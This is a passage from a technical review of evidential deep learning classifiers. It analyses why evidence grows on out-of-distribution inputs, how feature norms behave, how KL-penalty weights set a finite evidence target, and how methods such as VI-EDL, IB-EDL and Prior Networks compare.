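| 100 | 298 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The softmax classifier becomes certain in both directions, but the evidential one does so only in direction A. With softplus or ReLU, its expected probabilities there approach 2/3 and 1/3, the ratio of the positive slopes, and the classifier becomes certain of that two-to-one split. A detector based on entropy would still measure some uncertainty, but one based on vacuity would measure none. With the exponential, the class with the steepest slope also takes all the probability.

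For a linear classifier, evidence must grow without bound along at least half of all directions, because if every logit falls in one direction, every logit rises in the opposite direction. Two ReLU units, however, can compute the logit 5 − |x|, which falls on both sides of zero, so a ReLU network's evidence could in principle shrink in every direction. The evidential version is therefore weaker than the original theorem, since it does not force the network to be confident almost everywhere. But nothing in ordinary training favors downward slopes where there is no data.

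The theorem is also consistent with the decomposition into norms and a cosine. Once α is large enough, each feature changes linearly with α or stays constant. If any feature keeps changing, the feature vector's direction converges while its length grows in proportion to α. Far from the data, the evidence therefore keeps growing even though the input doesn't match any class better.

Accounting for uncertainty in the weights can limit this effect. In two-class networks with an ordinary probability output, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) replace the last layer's fixed weights with a Gaussian distribution in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*. As the input grows, the average logit and its standard deviation grow together. Their approximate formula for confidence divides the average logit by √(1 + (π/8) × variance), so the ratio levels off and confidence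 stays below 1.

The limit may still be high. Suppose the average logit on a familiar input is 4 and both the average and the standard deviation scale with α. If the variance on the familiar input is 1, confidence there is 97% and rises to 99.8% far away. If the variance is 16, the far-away limit drops to 83%, but confidence on the familiar input also drops, to 81%. Kristiadi and colleagues describe the same trade-off for their prior variance. Increasing it lowers confidence far away, but setting it too high also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. Their proofs cover only two classes, although their experiments include more.

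### Why the theorem says little about photographs

Pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1, which limits how far an image can be scaled up. A grey image with every pixel at 0.5 turns white when its values double, and cannot be scaled further. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values of at most 1, so it lies at most about 55 units from a black image. Hein and colleagues therefore note that their theorem does not directly apply to images, and they train on noise to reduce confidence on images.

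An image of a digit is unfamiliar to an animal classifier, but it is not far away in this sense. Its pixel values may even be closer to zero than those of the training photographs. If such an image gets high evidence, the cause must be how the network transforms it, which the theorem does not describe.

The theorem matters more for inputs without natural limits, such as sensor readings or laboratory values. If someone enters a weight in grams instead of kilograms, that input becomes a thousand times too large. The argument holds along any straight line, not only lines through the origin, so one extreme variable is enough to move the input into a region where evidence grows without limit.

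### Whether unfamiliar inputs have larger features

Tang and colleagues argue that enlarged features and weights turn an evidential classifier into a "numerical amplifier" that maps even meaningless noise to large evidence. They suggest that in medical images, variations in staining and acquisition overstimulate the network's filters and produce abnormally large features.

Tang and colleagues' direct evidence consists of three images, one each from CIFAR-10, BloodMNIST (microscope pictures of blood cells) and PathMNIST (slides of colorectal tissue). They passed the images through a ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network, and plotted the distribution of each image's 512 activations. The CIFAR-10 activations were concentrated in a narrow range, while the medical ones had longer tails. Three images cannot establish a general pattern. The comparison also does not match the claim, because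 it contrasts datasets rather than the ID and OOD inputs of one classifier. Tang and colleagues used it to explain why OOD detection was worse for networks trained on BloodMNIST than for those trained on CIFAR-10.

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) provides stronger support. Using publicly available networks for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, Müller and Hein compared the feature norms of ImageNet images with those of NINCO, a set of natural photographs that its creators checked to exclude ImageNet objects. NINCO images often had larger norms, in networks with and without extra pretraining. But noise and other synthetic images tended to have smaller norms than ImageNet images. Müller and Hein suggest that images with little variation, such as those of a single colour, activate the network only weakly.

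One reported exception among natural images is SwinV2-B, a transformer-based image network in which a large share of the OOD images had fairly small feature norms. So although OOD images often have larger norms, a large norm does not identify an image as OOD.

Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, report the opposite pattern. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they compared average activations on ImageNet images and on photographs of textures. They took each unit's mean, maximum and standard deviation across image positions, just before the network averages those positions into the feature vector. All three were higher on ImageNet images in most units. They state that the trend holds across other architectures and datasets, but its strength varies in their results. On EfficientNet-B0, the means separated ImageNet from textures poorly, while the maxima and standard deviations separated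 them more clearly.

Detectors that use the feature norm as a familiarity score rely on familiar inputs having larger features. Yu and colleagues built one and found that it works only when the norm is taken from the right block of layers. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, OOD images activated the last block strongly, so their norms overlapped with those of familiar images. One block earlier, OOD norms were smaller and easier to separate from familiar ones. Using the earlier block, their detector had an average FPR95 of 26% over six OOD datasets, ranging from 0.1% for cropped photographs of scenes to 63% for another set of scenes. For two ImageNet networks, VGG16 and MobileNetV3, the last block worked best.

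The main measurements differ in more than their conclusions:

| Study | Network and training data | OOD inputs | Quantity measured | Larger on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Hein | Several, ImageNet | Natural objects | Feature norm | Often OOD |
| Müller and Hein | Several, ImageNet | Noise, plain colours | Feature norm | Usually ID |
| Hassan and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Textures | Mean, maximum and spread of each unit | ID, in most units |
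| Yu and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Several image sets | Norm of the last block's activation map | Neither clearly |
| Yu and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Several image sets | Same, one block earlier | ID |

### What could reconcile the measurements

Much of the disagreement may come from the choice of OOD images. Müller and Hein found larger norms for natural objects and smaller ones for noise, while Hassan and colleagues plotted textures. Yu and colleagues observed that the effect of visual complexity varies with network depth. In their CIFAR-10 networks, simple images of house numbers from the SVHN dataset had low norms in every block except the last. Resized scenes with a lot of fine detail had higher norms than familiar images in the early blocks, which respond to edges, but their norms fell in deeper blocks, which respond to whole objects.

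Training can affect feature norms as much as the network's design does. Müller and Hein compared vision transformers with the same architecture and found very different distributions of norms. Norms varied little in a version trained with augreg, a tuned combination of data augmentation and regularisation. Another version started from the same pretrained weights, but its final training stage used different augmentations and a different learning rate. It was slightly more accurate, but its norms varied widely. Müller and Hein attribute earlier reports of smaller OOD norms mostly to simple networks and very long training.

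The size of the features still depends partly on the architecture. Yu and colleagues attribute the large OOD norms in the last block of ResNet-18 to batch normalisation, which standardises activations using the mean and variance of the training data. This can turn an unusual input's activations into large values, which the network then adds to the block's input. Moving the normalisation ahead of the convolution reduced their detector's average FPR95 from 26% to 21%, although the detector did worse on textures.

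Hassan and colleagues also suspect that newer activation functions, such as GELU and SiLU, make familiar and unfamiliar features overlap more. Their ResNet-18 experiments on CIFAR-10 do not clearly support this. With the energy score (the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits), FPR95 was 36% with ReLU but only 22% with SiLU and 21% with GELU. On CIFAR-100, all three were close to 70%.

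Finally, an input can have lower activations in most units and still have a higher norm. Suppose a familiar image activates each of 100 units at 1, which gives a norm of 10. An unfamiliar image activates 99 of them at 0.5 and one at 12. Its norm is about 13 because the norm squares each value. If a class has a large weight on that one unit, the unfamiliar image can also get more evidence for that class. This would fit with the success of ReAct, a detector that caps individual activations. Hassan and colleagues describe it as a remedy for abnormally large activations on OOD inputs.

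These ImageNet and CIFAR-10 comparisons show how features can behave, but they all used ordinary classifiers, so they don't show how an evidential loss affects features. The CIFAR-10 averages from Chen and colleagues are more relevant. In those results, the 2018 method with its penalty gave OOD images only about a tenth as much evidence as familiar ones.

OOD features can therefore cause false confidence under a fixed cut-off even when they are smaller than familiar ones, because evidence grows for both. Suppose an OOD image has half the feature norm and half the cosine of a familiar image. With ReLU evidence and no bias, it gets a quarter of the evidence. If the familiar image has 40 units of evidence, the OOD image has 10 and, with ten classes, a vacuity of 0.5. If training raises the familiar image's evidence to 1,000 units, the OOD image's evidence rises to 250 and its vacuity falls to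 0.04.

### Changing the norm while keeping the direction

Comparing norms can show that feature size correlates with the error, but testing whether size causes it requires changing the norms. Müller and Hein ran this test on a different detector, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector lies from the nearest class average after allowing for the spread of the training features. They multiplied SwinV2-B's features for OOD images from NINCO by a constant and left its ImageNet features unchanged. At the original size, FPR95 was 58%. The detector detected every OOD image when the features were doubled in size and none when they were about halved.

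Size therefore strongly affected the result, but in the opposite direction from its effect on evidence. A longer vector is further from the class averages, so the Mahalanobis detector scores it as less familiar, whereas a linear evidence layer gives it more evidence if its cosine is positive. Removing size helps only where size was misleading. When Müller and Hein rescaled all features to length 1, including those used to fit the detector, FPR95 fell from 58% to 31%, but for the augreg transformer, whose norms already varied little, it rose from 31% to 36%.

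An experiment by Yu and colleagues is closer to an evidential classifier. They kept the direction of the last block's features but replaced their norm with the norm from the better block, then recalculated the energy score. Energy is the logarithm of total evidence when the evidence function is the exponential, so it ranks inputs exactly as vacuity would. Average FPR95 improved in all three CIFAR-10 networks:

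| Network | Original norm | Norm from the better block |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 29.7% | 17.6% |
| WideResNet-28 | 28.7% | 24.0% |
| VGG11 | 46.5% | 35.4% |

The improvement shows that the last block's norm was a worse guide than the norm that replaced it. It does not show that the original norm was harmful, because the replacement also added useful information about familiarity. Giving every input the same norm separates the two explanations, because it removes the original norm without adding that information.

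### A diagnostic for a trained classifier

The following procedure needs a network with a linear last layer and some OOD data that will not be used in the final test. It requires no training beyond the run being investigated.

1. Set aside held-out ID images and at least two sets of OOD images, such as photographs of other objects and simple textures or noise. Müller and Hein's results suggest that these can have opposite effects on the norm. If no OOD data are available, cut training images into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffle the pieces, as Yu and colleagues did to choose a block.
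2. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), run all the sets with the network in evaluation mode. For each image, record total evidence and vacuity, and for the class with the highest logit record the feature norm, weight norm, cosine and bias. Plot medians and a range such as the 5th to 95th percentile, because a few very large norms can dominate an average.
3. At the end of training, save the feature vectors and calculate the median feature norm R of the ID images.
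4. Replace each feature vector f with R × f/‖f‖. Pass the result through the unchanged last layer, including its biases, and recompute evidence and vacuity.
5. Compare AUROC, FPR95 and the share of OOD inputs above the intended vacuity cut-off before and after rescaling.
6. Repeat the rescaling with smaller and larger values of R.

We can trace the growth of a logit using the norms and cosine logged during training. If the bias is small and the cosine is positive, the log of the logit is approximately the sum of the logs of the weight norm, the feature norm and the cosine. Suppose that between two epochs the typical OOD logit triples from 4 to 12, while the weight norm rises from 1 to 1.5, the feature norm rises from 10 to 20, and the cosine stays at 0.4. On a log scale, the feature norm then accounts for 63% of the growth and the weight norm for 37%. If the cosine had doubled to 0.8 and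 the feature norm had stayed at 10, the network would have been learning to place unfamiliar inputs closer to a known class.

Rescaling all features to a common norm R tests whether differences in feature norm cause the false confidence. The next table uses R = 20, ten classes, a weight norm of 1, no bias and softplus evidence, and assumes that only one class receives evidence.

| Input | Feature norm | Cosine | Vacuity before | Vacuity after |
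|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | 20 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| OOD, large and poorly aligned | 60 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| OOD, normal size and well aligned | 20 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| OOD, small and well aligned | 8 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

Tang and colleagues describe OOD inputs whose features are large but poorly aligned. These inputs look more familiar to the classifier than in-distribution inputs until rescaling removes the advantage of size. If most OOD inputs behave this way, rescaling raises AUROC, and a remedy that limits feature magnitude has a good chance of helping.

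When an unfamiliar image has features of normal size that align well with a known class, their direction is the likely cause of the overconfidence. The network has given the image almost the same features as that class, so limiting their size cannot separate the two. An input with small, well-aligned features also has a misleading direction, but before rescaling, its low norm compensated for this. If rescaling lowers AUROC, the norm was useful for detection, and a method that discards it may make detection worse.

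Rescaling to a single R can miss growth that all inputs share. If ID and OOD images both have a vacuity near 0 before and after rescaling, a smaller R may still separate them. With the weights fixed and all norms equal, inputs differ only in direction. If some smaller R gives ID images low vacuity and OOD images high vacuity, the directions are good enough and the overall scale is the problem. If no R does, the features need to change. Any rise in evidence that remains when R is close to zero comes from the biases, which rescaling does not change.

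If some classes attract most of the falsely confident predictions, comparing their weight norms with those of other classes helps to locate the cause, since a longer weight vector produces more evidence at the same cosine. If OOD feature norms are large, recording the norm after each block shows where they grow. A sudden rise in the last block, as in ResNet-18, suggests a problem with that block's design or normalisation rather than with the image as a whole.

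The test rescales only the inputs to the last layer of a trained network. Training with a fixed feature norm would change the gradients and could change the directions the network learns. A good result after rescaling is therefore a reason to try training this way, but it does not predict how much that would help.

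## Choosing a penalty that gives evidence a finite target

If the rescaling test shows that the overall scale is the problem, the most direct remedy is a loss with a minimum at a finite amount of evidence. The full KL penalty provides one because, unlike the masked version, it also penalizes evidence for the correct class. The penalty's weight determines the target amount of evidence. Too large a weight can stop the network from learning, and no weight guarantees low evidence for OOD inputs.

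### The exact target under the digamma loss

The arithmetic is simplest with the digamma loss, which treats each label as a random draw from the class probabilities (a categorical likelihood). With a penalty weight λ, the loss on one training example is:

ψ(S) − ψ(alpha_c) + λ × KL(predicted Dirichlet ‖ flat Dirichlet)

Suppose again that only the correct class has evidence e. Write ψ′ for the slope of the digamma function. The slope of the data term is −[ψ′(e + 1) − ψ′(e + K)], and the slope of the penalty is λe times the same bracket. Together they give:

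slope of the loss = (λe − 1) × [ψ′(e + 1) − ψ′(e + K)]

The bracket is always positive because ψ′ decreases. The loss therefore falls until e reaches 1/λ and rises afterwards. With ten classes, the targets are:

| λ | Evidence for the correct class | Vacuity | Probability of the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

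A low target makes the network underconfident, as the last column shows. With λ = 0.1, a network that has learned its task perfectly still gives the correct class a probability of only 55%.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, prove a more general result that also covers ambiguous images. Suppose near-identical images carry label k with probability q_k. Divided by λ, the average loss is the average, over the predicted Dirichlet, of:

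log(predicted density) − log(flat density) − (1/λ) × sum over k of q_k log p_k

A Dirichlet density is proportional to a product of powers of the p_k, so the last two terms are, up to a constant, the negative log density of a Dirichlet with parameters 1 + q_k/λ. The whole expression is the KL divergence of the predicted Dirichlet from this Dirichlet, plus a constant, so it is smallest when the two match. The best output is therefore the flat prior plus 1/λ units of evidence, divided among the classes in proportion to their true label probabilities. With λ = 0.01 and a 60/40 split, the two classes get 60 and 40 units. An image with only one possible label also gets 100 units in total, so its vacuity is the same.

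Carlotti and colleagues derive the same target differently and warn about memorisation. If a network can fit every training image separately, it assigns all 1/λ units of evidence to whichever label that image carries. An ambiguous image then gets the same output as a clear one, instead of evidence split between its plausible labels.

Sensoy and colleagues' 2018 penalty masks the correct class, although both papers describe it as a full KL penalty. The theorem therefore does not apply to the 2018 loss. A claim that standard EDL has a fixed target is worth checking against the penalty in the code.

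### Choosing the weight

Solving the formula for λ gives λ = u/(K(1 − u)), where K is the number of classes and u is the desired vacuity on clean training images. A vacuity of 0.1 requires 90 units of evidence and λ = 0.011 with ten classes, but 900 units and λ = 0.0011 with a hundred. Keeping λ = 0.01 when moving from ten classes to a hundred would raise the target vacuity from 0.09 to 0.5 and lower the correct class's probability from 92% to about 50%.

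The target also depends on the constant added to each class's evidence. Chen, Gao and Xu (2024) made this constant adjustable in *R-EDL*, and in later work used validation data to choose 0.8 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for MNIST. With ten classes and 10 units of evidence, lowering the constant from 1 to 0.1 reduces the Dirichlet strength S from 20 to 11. *R-EDL* still computes vacuity as K/S, where K is the number of classes, so with a constant of 0.1 and no evidence, vacuity is 10 instead of 1. The later paper corrects this by multiplying K/S by the constant. Both formulas rank inputs the same way, but a fixed cut-off needs the corrected one.

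A target only matters if training lasts long enough to reach it. With softplus and a log-type loss, reaching ten times the evidence takes roughly a thousand times as long, so a target of 10,000 units may have no more effect than no penalty. Comparing the median evidence on training images with 1/λ shows whether the penalty or the length of training determines the amount of evidence.

### Squared error with a full penalty

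Tang and colleagues combine the full KL penalty with the squared-error loss in a method they call VI-EDL, short for variational inference EDL:

squared error + β × KL(predicted Dirichlet ‖ flat Dirichlet)

Shen and colleagues had written this objective two years earlier as their version of the 2018 loss. Tang and colleagues derive it by treating the class probabilities as a hidden variable and the network's Dirichlet as an approximation to their distribution given the label. They then maximise a lower bound on the log probability of the labels, known as the evidence lower bound. "Evidence" here means the probability of the observed data and is unrelated to e_k.

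The earlier Belief Matching method uses the same kind of derivation but with a categorical likelihood, which gives the digamma loss with a full KL penalty. Shen and colleagues show that the loss used in Posterior Networks is equivalent, because rewarding the Dirichlet's entropy differs only by a constant from penalising its distance from the flat prior. VI-EDL differs mainly in assuming that the label vector equals the class probabilities plus Gaussian noise, which produces squared error. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the strict bound corresponds to β = 2σ², so choosing β means choosing how noisy the labels are assumed to be. A β of 0.5 implies a σ of 0.5, and a β of 0.01 implies a σ of about 0.07.

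The target distribution is no longer a Dirichlet, so there is no simple formula for the optimum, but we can find it numerically. When only the correct class has evidence, the squared-error loss equals (K − 1)(K + 2)/(S(S + 1)), which is 108/(S(S + 1)) with ten classes. Setting the slope of the total loss to zero gives:

β × e × [ψ′(e + 1) − ψ′(e + 10)] = 108(2S + 1)/(S²(S + 1)²), with S = e + 10

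| β | Evidence for the correct class | Vacuity | Probability of the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 5.2 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| 0.05 | 11 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| 0.03 | 18 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| 0.01 | 38 | 0.21 | 0.81 |

These values come from fixing the evidence for the wrong classes at zero. If that evidence can vary too, the optimum shifts slightly. At β = 0.01, the correct class gets about 42 units of evidence and each wrong class gets about 0.1, for a vacuity of 0.19. The shift is smaller at larger β.

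The best S depends on the weight β differently under squared error than under the digamma loss, so a weight that suits one will not suit the other. With squared error and a small β, the best S is close to √(2(K + 2)/β), which means that ten times the evidence requires a β a hundred times smaller.

Tang and colleagues give two different sets of candidate values for β. In their experimental setup, they choose it from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, and settle on 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for BloodMNIST. In their sensitivity analysis, they say they chose it from 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1 in all experiments, which doesn't include the 0.5 used for CIFAR-10. For ten classes, the first set gives targets between 0.14 and 5 units, and the second between 5 and 38.

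At β = 0.5, a network that reached the minimum would have a vacuity of 0.97 on familiar images, so a cut-off of 0.5 would reject all of them. Accuracy could stay high because the correct class would still have the most evidence. However, the trained network may not have reached that minimum, because the penalty reaches its full weight only after a warm-up that takes 20 of the 30 training epochs.

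Tang and colleagues also varied β from 0.002 to 0.6, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and SVHN as the OOD data. Their method's AUROC stayed above that of three other evidential methods at most settings. The calculated evidence target falls from about 99 units to 0.3 as β rises over that range. The method's ranking of inputs is therefore fairly robust to β, but a vacuity cut-off chosen at one setting would not work at another.

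### What happens to ambiguous images

The choice of data term also decides what vacuity means for an ambiguous image. Take two classes and a penalty weight of 0.01, and compare images that always carry the same label with images whose labels split evenly. The lowest loss occurs at these totals:

| Data term | Evidence, consistent labels | Evidence, evenly split labels |
|---|---|---|
| Digamma | 100 | 100 |
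| Squared error | about 35 | about 97 |
| Marginal likelihood | about 99 | 0 |

Only the digamma loss gives both kinds of image the same vacuity. The marginal-likelihood loss depends only on the expected probabilities. For an ambiguous image, a flat Dirichlet already gives 50/50, so any evidence would add to the penalty without improving the fit, and the classifier's output is the same as for an unfamiliar image.

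Squared error does the reverse, because its variance part falls as 1/S when the labels are split but as 1/S² when they agree. Extra evidence therefore lowers the loss more for images with split labels, and the network ends up more certain that an ambiguous image is ambiguous than that a clear image belongs to its class. For a classifier that must separate ambiguity from ignorance, the digamma loss works better with a full KL penalty.

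### What VI-EDL's generalisation bound shows

Tang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much worse the loss can be on new data than on the training data. The bound shrinks as 1/√n with n training examples, and grows with the size of the inputs, the weight matrices and the factor (1/u_min − 1), where u_min is the lowest vacuity that the network outputs. More evidence lowers u_min and so loosens the bound.

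They conclude that alpha_k = e_k + 1 is optimal, because the bound also grows with the sum of the prior parameters. But they allow only parameters of at least 1, so 1 is optimal only because it is the smallest value allowed. Their result doesn't cover the offsets of 0.8 and 0.1 that Chen and colleagues found best on validation data. The bound also increases with β when the other quantities are fixed, so the same reasoning would favour having no penalty. In both cases, the setting that minimises the upper bound need not minimise the error itself.

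The bound gives no guarantee for OOD inputs, because it compares training data with new data from the same source. It also assumes a minimum vacuity, which already limits the evidence.

### Whether to extend the penalty or remove it

Chen and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion to Tang and colleagues about the KL term. Re-EDL, their successor to R-EDL, removes this masked penalty and the variance part of the loss. Sensoy and colleagues introduced the penalty to shrink total evidence to zero for images the network cannot classify. Chen and colleagues object that it pushes down the evidence for wrong classes on every training image, including correctly classified ones. A badly written 3 may look like an 8, and a network that must output zero evidence for "8" loses that information.

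A full KL penalty partly avoids this problem. The divergence from a flat Dirichlet is smaller when the evidence is less lopsided, so once the correct class has a lot of evidence, adding a little for the other classes lowers the penalty. With the digamma loss, however, the data term exactly cancels this effect when the labels always agree. If people always label such a 3 as a 3, "8" gets no evidence, however similar the shapes are, and Chen and colleagues' objection still applies. If they label it as an 8 one time in five, "8" gets a fifth of the evidence.

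In their experiments, removing the masked penalty mostly improved OOD detection. With the variance part already gone and an offset of 0.8, removing it raised the average area under the precision-recall curve on CIFAR-10 from 83.7% to 85.5%. Most of the gain came from house numbers (85.0% to 89.9%) and traffic signs (87.3% to 90.5%), while the score for faces fell by about one point.

When Chen and colleagues added strong noise to CIFAR-10 test images, the penalty raised the score for detecting them from 89.8% to 93.5%. It also helped a network that had only one training image for each of ten classes (73.1% against 71.4%), but with twenty images per class, the network scored higher without it (84.1% against 82.7%). They suggest that the penalty acts like weight decay, keeping the outputs in a narrower range and reducing overfitting.

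None of these comparisons includes a penalty on the correct class, so they do not show that extending the penalty to it would fail. Tang and colleagues tested this extension, the full KL penalty, on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary last layer. Adding it raised accuracy from 67% to 74%. AUROC rose from 33% to 83% on house numbers, from 65% to 73% on flowers, and from 62% to 78% on CIFAR-100.

These gains are large, but the baseline is suspiciously weak. An AUROC of 33% is worse than guessing, and Chen and colleagues' network reached 90% accuracy with the squared-error loss and no penalty. The two groups used different architectures, learning rates and numbers of epochs, so some of Tang and colleagues' improvement may come from fixing a badly trained network. A fair test would tune the settings for each version separately.

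### Why larger targets improved the ranking

Shen and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10 is harder to reconcile with the case for limiting evidence. They trained evidential classifiers with λ at 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and the average AUROC over four OOD datasets was higher at each smaller value of λ. By the formula above, λ = 0.0001 corresponds to a target of 10,000 units of evidence and a vacuity of 0.001 on familiar images.

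They explain this by comparing evidential classifiers with detectors based on the energy score. These detectors give familiar inputs a large total and unfamiliar inputs a small one. A larger target for familiar inputs separates the two groups more, as long as evidence for unfamiliar inputs does not rise equally fast.

A simpler possible explanation is that detection suffers because the network learns less useful features. A large λ weakens the learning signal for separating the classes, since with λ = 0.1 the loss is lowest when the correct class has a probability of only 55%. The experiment changes the target and the learning signal together, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

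The result shows that a lower target should not be expected to improve AUROC. But AUROC does not depend on scale, so the experiment does not show whether a fixed cut-off would work better with a smaller λ. There is good reason to try a small λ when inputs only need to be ranked. The target has to be fixed if a vacuity of 0.5 must mean the same thing after every training run, though this may make the ranking worse.

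### When low evidence stops the learning

A penalty that is too strong causes the opposite problem to unlimited evidence growth. It pushes training images into what Pandey and Yu call the zero-evidence region, where they stop contributing to learning. This affects softplus and the exponential as well as ReLU, since at a logit of −5 both pass back less than 1% of the gradient.

They demonstrated the effect by training a small ReLU network on four MNIST digits with the squared-error loss and no KL penalty. The network soon classified two correctly, but its evidence on the other two fell to zero and stayed there, so accuracy remained at 50%. A softmax network learned all four within a few steps.

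The masked KL penalty makes this worse, and a full KL penalty, which also pulls the correct class down, carries a similar risk. The exponential does not reliably prevent the problem, even though Pandey and Yu recommend it. In their CIFAR-100 test with a masked penalty of weight 1, 97% of the 50,000 training images had almost no evidence under the exponential, compared with 59% under softplus.

Their remedy adds a second term that rewards evidence for the correct class:

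−u × log(e_c)

Here e_c is the evidence for the correct class, and training treats the vacuity u as a constant. With the exponential, log(e_c) is the logit, so the term pushes that logit up with a gradient of size u, which is largest when there is no evidence. In the same test, only 30 images were left with almost no evidence.

As evidence grows, the data term weakens at the same rate as this push, so the push stays significant, contrary to what Pandey and Yu expect. With the exponential activation and a large e, the marginal-likelihood loss pushes the logit up with a gradient of about (K − 1)/S, and the new term adds K/S, which roughly doubles the rate of growth. Combined with a digamma loss and a full KL penalty of weight 0.01, the new term would move the ten-class target from 100 units to about 210.

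The 2025 version by Pandey and colleagues fixes this by switching the term off once the correct class's logit is positive. With the exponential evidence function, this happens at 1 unit of evidence, so the term doesn't shift a target of 100 units. They also introduce an evidence function that equals exp(o) when the logit o is negative and o + 1 when it is positive. This function keeps the exponential's stronger signal at low evidence without its rapid growth at high evidence.

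These additions change little when the KL penalty is moderate. On CIFAR-100, they raised accuracy with the exponential from 75.8% to 76.0%. But with a strong penalty (a weight of 1), ordinary EDL's accuracy fell to 34%, while the regularised version reached about 70%.

The collapsed network had a lower expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its actual accuracy. Its error was 1.6%, against 26.4% for the regularised network. But a network that is highly uncertain about most inputs can be well calibrated and still be useless. When tuning a KL penalty, it is therefore worth tracking accuracy and the share of training images with a vacuity above 0.99. A rise in that share during warm-up suggests that the penalty's weight is too large.

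### An information penalty for language models

Information-bottleneck EDL (IB-EDL) instead uses a penalty that limits the information reaching the evidence layer. Li and colleagues developed it for language models that answer multiple-choice questions, where each answer option is a class. *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning* (McNamara, 2026) describes IB-EDL as adapting the squared-error loss and adding a term, weighted by β, that penalises how much information the model's internal representation retains. The penalty is meant to make the network keep only what it needs for a correct answer, and so produce less unnecessary evidence.

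*Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos* (2026) uses IB-EDL as a baseline and reports some practical settings. Training adds Gaussian noise to the representation, with 20 random draws per example, and evaluation uses no noise. The final weight of the KL penalty is zero because the information term already limits evidence. The remaining setting, β, was tuned separately for each combination of model and dataset. The main drawbacks are the extra sampling during training and the repeated tuning.

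Li and colleagues reported AUROCs between 85% and 95% for a version of Llama3-8B trained on OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions. McNamara found that their code scored the OOD questions as if they had five options. Since vacuity is K/S, counting an extra class raises the vacuity of OOD questions even if the model's answers do not change. With four options throughout, the AUROCs were much lower:

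| OOD questions | Standard EDL, original code | IB-EDL, original code | Standard EDL, McNamara's code | IB-EDL, McNamara's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MMLU) | 92% | 87% | 90% | 72% |
| Harder science (ARC-C) | 60% | 67% | 58% | 63% |
| Easier science (ARC-E) | 55% | 60% | 49% | 55% |
| Common sense (CSQA) | 65% | 60% | 59% | 69% |

IB-EDL has no consistent advantage over standard EDL at detecting unfamiliar questions. It did better on both sets of science questions, which resemble the training data, but worse on mathematics, where detection should be easiest. On common-sense questions, which method did better depended on the implementation. McNamara still considers IB-EDL useful for calibration, since it generally kept or improved accuracy and lowered calibration error.

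### The target does not depend on the amount of data

With a full KL penalty, the optimal total evidence is 1/λ whether the training set has a hundred images or a million. Carlotti and colleagues state this result in terms of vacuity, which equals K/(K + 1/λ) at the optimum for any sample size. But vacuity is supposed to measure missing knowledge, which more data should reduce.

Shen and colleagues confirmed the problem by training evidential classifiers on datasets of different sizes. Accuracy on test images rose with more data, but the average epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. They measured this uncertainty by mutual information, which reflects how much the plausible sets of class probabilities differ. In a second test, the reported aleatoric uncertainty changed with λ, even though the ambiguity of the images stayed the same.

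A finite target gives vacuity a stable scale, but low vacuity on a familiar image shows only that training reached the target the user set. To address this, Carlotti and colleagues replace that fixed target with an estimate of how many training examples lie near the input.

### The penalty acts only on the inputs in the training set

Even with a penalty, the loss covers only training images. Two networks that both output 100 units of evidence on every training image have the same loss, even if one outputs none for OOD images and the other outputs 1,000 units. A lower target will usually lower the evidence for OOD inputs too, because all inputs share the same weights, but the loss does not require this.

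Unusually large features can still push evidence above the target. Suppose a familiar image has a feature norm of 20, a cosine of 0.9 and 100 units of evidence from a linear layer with softplus. With the same layer, an OOD image with a norm of 60 and a cosine of 0.4 gets about 133 units. The penalty has fixed the scale for familiar images, but the classifier is still more confident on the OOD image.

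Prior Networks, which Malinin and Gales introduced in 2018, address this by also training on OOD examples. Their explicit targets are a concentrated Dirichlet with many units for the correct class on ID images and a flat Dirichlet on OOD images. Shen and colleagues show that the 2019 version has the same objective on ID images as the digamma loss with a full KL penalty. It differs only by adding a term that penalises evidence on OOD examples. The 2018 version measures the KL divergence in the opposite direction and needs an extra classification loss to reach high accuracy.

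Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, compare Prior Networks with the 2018 EDL method and attribute their different behaviour to this use of OOD examples. They find that EDL's uncertainty partly reflects which classes the network tends to confuse, and suspect that the KL penalty causes EDL to mix ambiguity with ignorance. This fits the analysis of the masked penalty, which limits evidence only on training images with conflicting labels. Without OOD examples, the network can learn to output high vacuity mainly from those images.

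OOD examples must be collected or generated, and they can cover only some of the inputs that the classifier may later receive. A network trained with textures and noise as OOD examples may learn to output little evidence for those but remain confident on photographs of unfamiliar objects. In Shen and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the 2019 Prior Network had no clear advantage over Belief Matching, which uses no OOD examples, and the Prior Network's performance was sensitive to the choice of architecture. If representative OOD data are available, adding them is still the most direct way to make the loss penalise evidence on unfamiliar inputs.

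## Normalising the logits during training

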